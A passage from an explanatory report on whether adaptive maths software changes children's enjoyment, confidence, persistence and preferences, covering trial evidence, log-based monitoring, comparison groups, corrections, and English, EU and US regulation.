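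Adaptive maths software does not seem to make children enjoy maths less, on average, while they are using it. The evidence for this in the table is fairly good. Enjoyment rose slightly with Maths-Whizz and didn't change detectably with ALEKS. In the Chinese trial that compared software with workbooks, pupils who used the software liked their maths class a little more.

There is also some evidence that such software makes children more confident. Pupils' belief in their own ability rose with ST Math and Maths-Whizz, and in the German trial of Math Garden. It did not rise with ALEKS, whose users were several years older and sometimes lost progress when they made mistakes.

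The evidence in the table is much weaker for intrinsic motivation. Two evaluations found no clear effect, and the third was very unlikely to detect one. For persistence, the table includes only a single choice task with teenagers. The South African trial of retry prompts measured persistence only inside the program. None of this evidence can reveal a change that appears only after children stop using the software, such as the undermining effect.

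### How developers and critics could read the table

Before the trial's results came out, Whizz Education said in *A Year of Learning* that Maths-Whizz was raising confidence. It based this on its own monitoring and what schools had told it. The trial then found a small rise in pupils' belief in their ability, so the company was right about the direction. The company's later page, *Evidence Backed*, leads with the extra progress in maths "from just 32 Minutes a Week".

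A developer could fairly say that if adaptive software were putting children off maths, a year-long trial with thousands of pupils should have found some sign of it. She could add that enjoying maths at the age of eight is worth something even if the reason is a penguin character, and that nobody asks textbook publishers to show what children do after they stop using the textbook. The last point is a good one, and the best answer to it is that a software developer, unlike a textbook publisher, can test a new version every month and keep whichever one children spend longest with.

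A critic could point to the one evaluation that observed a choice, which found fewer pupils choosing hard questions. Pupils in the Maths-Whizz trial used the software for only about half an hour a week, so the trial provides little evidence about schools that use such software for two hours a day. Any harm could also be uneven, as the benefit was in the ST Math study, so a trial that reported only the average might miss it.

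The developer has the better case on enjoyment during use. The critic is right that nobody has properly studied what happens afterwards, but that gap is not evidence of harm. The Dominican finding is one result among thirty, and it would be much stronger evidence if a second trial replicated it with the same choice task, particularly in children of Nora's age.

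## Monitor the software in use and correct it

A trial tests one version of a program, but the supplier may release another the following month, and the trial's results may not apply to it. For as long as children use the software, suppliers need to keep checking whether it is changing their motivation, persistence or preferences. They can do much of this by analysing usage logs, keeping a small comparison group and occasionally asking children to choose between two tasks.

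### What usage logs can show

Logs record several things that would change if children became less persistent or came to prefer short tasks, but all of them would also change if the tasks got harder.

| What the log shows | What it might mean | How harder tasks could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More skipped tasks | Children give up sooner | More tasks are beyond them |
| More hint requests | Children have come to rely on help | They need more help |
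| More rapid guessing | Children want to get through without thinking | They don't understand the question |
| More children leaving early | Persistence has fallen | Children make more errors in a row |
| Fewer long tasks chosen | Children prefer short work | The long tasks on offer are harder than before |

Johansson, Savi and colleagues (2026) show in *Three Strikes and Who is Out?* how strongly difficulty could affect quitting. They studied more than 200,000 Dutch primary pupils who used Math Garden's addition game, and counted a pupil as quitting if she left before finishing a ten-item round. Pupils were about six times as likely to quit after one error as after a correct answer, and almost fifteen times as likely after two errors in a row.

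Suppose Nora moves from the game's medium setting, where she gets 75% of items right, to the difficult one, where she gets 60% right. The chance that she gets two given items in a row wrong rises from

0.25 × 0.25 = 6%

to

0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

A pupil given harder tasks would probably quit more often even if she reacted to errors as before. A supplier should therefore compare how often pupils quit after the same number of errors at the same difficulty. It can also keep a small set of tasks that never change and give every pupil a few of them each month. If pupils skip those tasks more often too, a harder task library can't be the reason.

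The supplier also needs a dated record of what was on the screen. Siyavula's bright orange button, for example, led to more retries. Anyone who saw only the number of retries might have thought the pupils had changed.

Logs can also show how much of a lesson pupils spend working. *Coasting Through Class* (Gurung, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used classmates' activity to work out when each lesson on ASSISTments, an American maths platform, began and ended. The 1,425 pupils practised for 40% of the available time. Most of the lost time came after pupils had stopped for the lesson, but some had stopped because they had finished their work. When the researchers excluded early stops by pupils who had completed an assignment, the lost share fell from 60% to 32%.

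The same logs record that some pupils finished their first assignment and went on to another, which is closer to a free choice. These pupils did better on standardised tests. A supplier could track how often pupils go on to another assignment, but it would need to know whether the teacher had made one available and whether the teacher had told them to do it.

### Gaming the system and trying again

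Researchers say that a pupil is *gaming the system* when she exploits features of the software to get through tasks without learning. If Nora enters 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7 within six seconds, or clicks through the hints until one gives the answer, she is probably gaming the system. To build a detector, researchers typically look at short stretches of the log, such as twenty seconds or eight actions, and mark those that look like gaming. They then write rules or train a model to make the same judgements.

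Laziness may not fully explain why pupils game the software. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied ten university students as they talked through their work in a chemistry tutor. While gaming, the students often said more than at other times and were more likely to notice errors, but they planned less. A study of ten adults can't tell us much about children. However, the paper also cites an earlier study in which features of the software explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as pupils' own traits did. If gaming rises after a new release, the supplier should first check whether the release caused it.

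Reading difficulty is one such feature. Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues, in *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior*, found more gaming in maths lessons with a lot of text (19% of the stretches examined) than in other lessons (15%). In an experiment with about 8,000 pupils, a clearer version of one lesson reduced gaming from 8.4% to 7.6% among stronger readers and made no difference to it among weaker ones. Yet the weaker readers benefited most from the clearer version, mastering the lesson at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time, which a supplier would have missed by measuring only gaming.

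Detectors can also become less accurate as the software changes, a problem Levin, Baker and colleagues examine in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*. Most detectors look for quick guesses and misuse of hints, which are easiest to spot in short exercises. *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation* (Zhang, Baker and McLaren, 2025) compares two ways of using language models to detect gaming in written explanations.

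*Productive persistence* is at the other extreme. A pupil keeps working to overcome a difficulty, for example by redoing a problem she scored badly on. Vanacore (2024), in *Nuances in Efficacy of Computer-Based Learning Platforms*, found that pupils became more likely to try again when a maths program presented poor results as failure in a game. But the benefit of trying again depended on the program. Suppliers should therefore record what happens after a retry as well as the number of retries. If Nora redoes a problem and then solves a new one without help, her persistence has probably been useful.

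### A permanent comparison group

The supplier can't tell from logs what would have happened without personalisation, so it needs a permanent comparison group. Each September it could choose a small share of its new pupils at random and give them unpersonalised content for the year. They would use the same library for the same number of minutes as other pupils, but they would get equal numbers of long and short tasks, in an order that doesn't depend on their past choices. The software could still match difficulty to ability in both groups, since the supplier is testing the choice of content. With a new group each year, no child would go without personalised content for more than a year, and slow changes would still have time to appear.

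About every six weeks, both groups would see the same screen, offering a two-minute puzzle and a twenty-minute investigation on the same topic. The two buttons should look alike and swap places at random. Neither task should earn coins, and enough of the lesson should remain to finish either one. The software should let the child do the task she picks, but leave this choice out of the history it uses for recommendations so that the measurement doesn't affect what she sees next.

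Suppose each group has 2,000 pupils, and these shares choose the investigation:

| Group | September | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| Unpersonalised | 30% | 29% | −1 point |

Without the second group, the supplier might blame personalisation for the whole six-point fall. With it, the estimated effect is

(24 − 30) − (29 − 30) = −5 percentage points

Each share has some uncertainty from chance. If the four samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

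√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.71) / 2,000] = 0.020

or about two percentage points. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true effect is probably a fall of between one and nine points.

If the same children answered in September and June, the samples would not be independent. Each child's two answers would probably be similar, which would make the true standard error smaller. Assigning whole classes would make it larger. With 25 pupils per class and a within-class correlation of 0.10, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, and a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

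### What to check before acting

The supplier should first check who answered, because many of the keenest pupils in the personalised group may have finished the course before June. It should also check that both groups got investigations of similar difficulty, because pupils in one group may have moved on to harder topics, and a twenty-minute task is much less attractive on a topic they barely understand.

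Monthly checks will produce false alarms, just as measuring many outcomes does. With twelve independent results and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The supplier should decide in advance which month's result counts most, or repeat the measurement with other pupils before redesigning the software.

Even a reliable five-point fall shows only that pupils behave differently inside the software. Nora may have learned that this program's investigations are dull and still be just as keen on her board game. To find out whether the change extends beyond the software, the supplier could ask some schools to offer pupils from both groups a similar choice on paper, with the software off.

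Finally, the size of the fall matters. The list for Nora and Oliver's school called for a change in the mix of tasks if the share of children choosing projects fell by 10 points or more. Here even the largest likely fall is slightly under 10 points. The school could not yet justify demanding a redesign, but the supplier would have good reason to look for the cause. It could do so by changing one suspected feature for a randomly chosen part of the personalised group.

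### Corrections and their costs

Each correction needs two retests, one with new pupils to see whether it prevents the change, and one with pupils who have already changed to see whether it reverses it. The results can differ. In the earlier example of puzzles and projects, an even display would have kept Nora's average taste from shifting, but showing her more projects afterwards did not easily bring it back.

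**Change the scoring rule.** If the software favours puzzles because children finish more of them, the supplier can give more credit for finishing a project. Nora finishes 90% of the puzzles she picks and 50% of the projects, so a finished project has to count for more than

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

finished puzzles before the software gains more from a project. The cost is a lower completion rate, and if the weight is too high, the software will push projects on children who aren't ready for them. For the retest, a random half of new pupils would get the new rule, and both halves would later choose between a long and a short task.

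**Penalising preference shifts** suits software that plans ahead to increase engagement. Carroll and colleagues tested a penalised objective, which has worked only in simulations and reduced engagement there. In real use, it could also hold back a child like Oliver who is starting to enjoy reading.

The method needs a model of how children's preferences change, and the model is more trustworthy if it is trained on data from many different ways of choosing content. The permanent comparison group would supply some of that variety. Before using the penalty, the supplier should check that the model can predict the choices of pupils whose data was not used to train it, including pupils in the comparison group. The retest then repeats the same choice between tasks, with the penalty switched on for a random half of pupils.

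**Fading the rewards.** If coins have replaced a child's own reasons for doing fractions, the software could give coins for every item at first, then for every fifth item, then not at all. Some children will do less practice, especially those who had little interest to begin with. Observers have to wait a few weeks after the last coins before they retest both groups by offering them fractions on paper among other activities.

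If instant answers have made children quicker to give up, the natural correction is to **require an attempt before help**, but a strict version could harm children who use help well. In *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024), 779 American pupils did the same algebra problems in nine half-hour sessions. Half of them, chosen at random, could get hints and see at once whether an answer was right. The others got neither until they had finished the whole problem set.

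Immediate help raised algebra scores by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations among the quarter of pupils least inclined to game the system, and lowered them by a negligible 0.02 among the quarter most inclined to. Delaying help for everyone would have lowered the careful pupils' scores considerably and barely raised the others'. The researchers were only about 93% sure that the effect differed in this direction, and they did not measure persistence.

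Asking for one attempt is much milder than withholding all feedback until the end, so it should do less harm. Vanacore and colleagues suggest removing immediate help only when a pupil seems to be gaming the software. They warn that this could frustrate pupils, and a faulty detector would take help away from children who need it. The retest should include hard problems with the hint button off, and an unfamiliar puzzle to separate persistence from skill at algebra.

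**The supplier could lengthen the tasks**, for example by replacing ten fraction questions with one twenty-minute problem, such as planning a party on a fixed budget. Children will leave more tasks unfinished and cover fewer skills. How the software adds length also matters. *When the Finish Line Moves* points out that programs that add similar problems when a pupil makes a mistake could lower persistence by making the end seem further away. If Nora thinks she has two questions left and then sees five, she may stop. The supplier should tell her the length at the start and keep to it. For the retest, both groups could do the two-week class project suggested earlier as a measure of open-ended work.

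### England's product safety standards

Official guidance in England now covers several of these corrections. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out safety standards for generative AI products in schools. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

In its standards, the Department for Education expects developers to publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. This is close to writing down a prediction and deciding when to test it. But the Department doesn't specify which outcomes to measure, so a supplier could list only test scores and never look at what children choose to do. Schools should ask for at least one measure of persistence or free choice, taken with the product switched off.

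Products should also detect when pupils ask the software to do their thinking, for example by clicking a button for the full solution, and report to teachers how often this happens and how much of the work the software does. The software should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt", with exceptions such as when pupils review earlier material. The standards let suppliers decide what counts as genuine, so a reviewer should still type an arbitrary answer, such as "7", and check whether the full solution appears.

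Suppliers should not design interactions to prolong use for engagement or revenue. Products should have default time limits, including one that pupils can't bypass but a teacher can override by recording a reason. This gives teachers grounds to question a weekly minutes target with no upper limit.

The rule on rewards is stricter, requiring them to be transparent, low-stakes, educationally justified and unconnected with real-world benefits or social status. Nora's virtual trophies might meet it, but the Freadom contest almost certainly would not, because it had a leaderboard and gave away books. Yet pupils in that contest's schools read more in the app even after the prizes had ended, so the rule would exclude one of the few reward schemes with encouraging evidence. The rule is still a reasonable precaution for untested products, but it does not summarise what the experiments found.

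In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspects that many tools schools are using or trying out don't yet meet the new standards. He also wants pupils to have a stronger role in deciding whether tools are ready. That would help with drift, because pupils can say which changes in themselves they would want.

The standards are guidance for generative AI, so they cover "adaptive content" only in generative products. They clearly include a chatbot that writes fraction problems about football, but not an older program that picks ready-made exercises with a rating formula, even though that program could change children's preferences in the same way. If a supplier adds an AI tutor to an old exercise program, the standards clearly apply to the tutor, but it is less clear that they apply to the algorithm that picks the exercises. A school can avoid the question by putting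 the same requirements into its contract for any adaptive product.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and covers both generative and non-generative AI. It treats AI as high-risk if schools use it to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. A program that chooses Nora's next exercise based on an estimate of her ability seems to fit that description. An app that only predicts which stories she will like might not, although it could influence her tastes more.

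Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and monitor their products after sale. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act won't specifically require anyone to measure persistence or preferences. A supplier could include a comparison group in its monitoring, but it could also comply by monitoring mainly for errors and discrimination.

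The US Department of Education has brought schools and suppliers together to discuss what they owe each other. Vereb, in *Schools and Edtech Providers Must Work Together*, a principal's account from December 2026, describes a forum where nearly 100 participants wrote open letters. Educators asked companies to demonstrate their products' impact and protect data, and companies asked schools for clear learning goals and honest feedback. These requests are sensible, but the letters don't oblige companies to do anything, so an American school that wants a comparison group will probably have to negotiate for one.

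### Is the monitoring itself intrusive?

A parent might accept software recording Nora's answers but reasonably object to a company studying whether she gives up easily. A label such as "low persistence" could affect how teachers treat her, and could follow her to her next school after it has stopped being true. Some groups of pupils could also be given the label more often than others. Gurung and colleagues found that the share of lesson time pupils lost differed by gender and by whether they had a special education plan.

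Such labels would also be unreliable for most children. In their main analysis of individual differences, Johansson and colleagues included only pupils with at least 50 sessions and 10 early exits, because the model needed that much data. This left about 4,000 of nearly 106,000 pupils, fewer than 4%. Among these pupils, the tendency to quit after errors was fairly consistent between addition and subtraction (a correlation of 0.64). But both games belong to the same program, so the correlation doesn't show how a child behaves elsewhere.

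The supplier can look for drift without labelling individual children. The comparison in the example needs only 2,000 pupils per group and, for each choice, a record of the group, the date, the software version and the task picked. The supplier can link a child's choices in September and June with a random code and delete the code after the final calculation. Schools would see results for the whole group, and nobody would get a persistence score for Nora. Measurements outside the software can come from a small sample of classes whose families have agreed to take part.

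Group results can hide a child who has changed a great deal, but her teacher can notice that without a score from the software.

England's standards call for reports on each learner's time and engagement, which means more monitoring of individuals. But under the same standards, suppliers should keep only the minimum data necessary for monitoring and safeguarding and use it for nothing else. A supplier should therefore not quietly reuse safeguarding records to study preferences. It should tell families about the comparison group, collect only the facts it needs for the comparison and let children opt out. If too many do, the group may no longer resemble the other pupils, and the supplier will have to say so when it reports the result.
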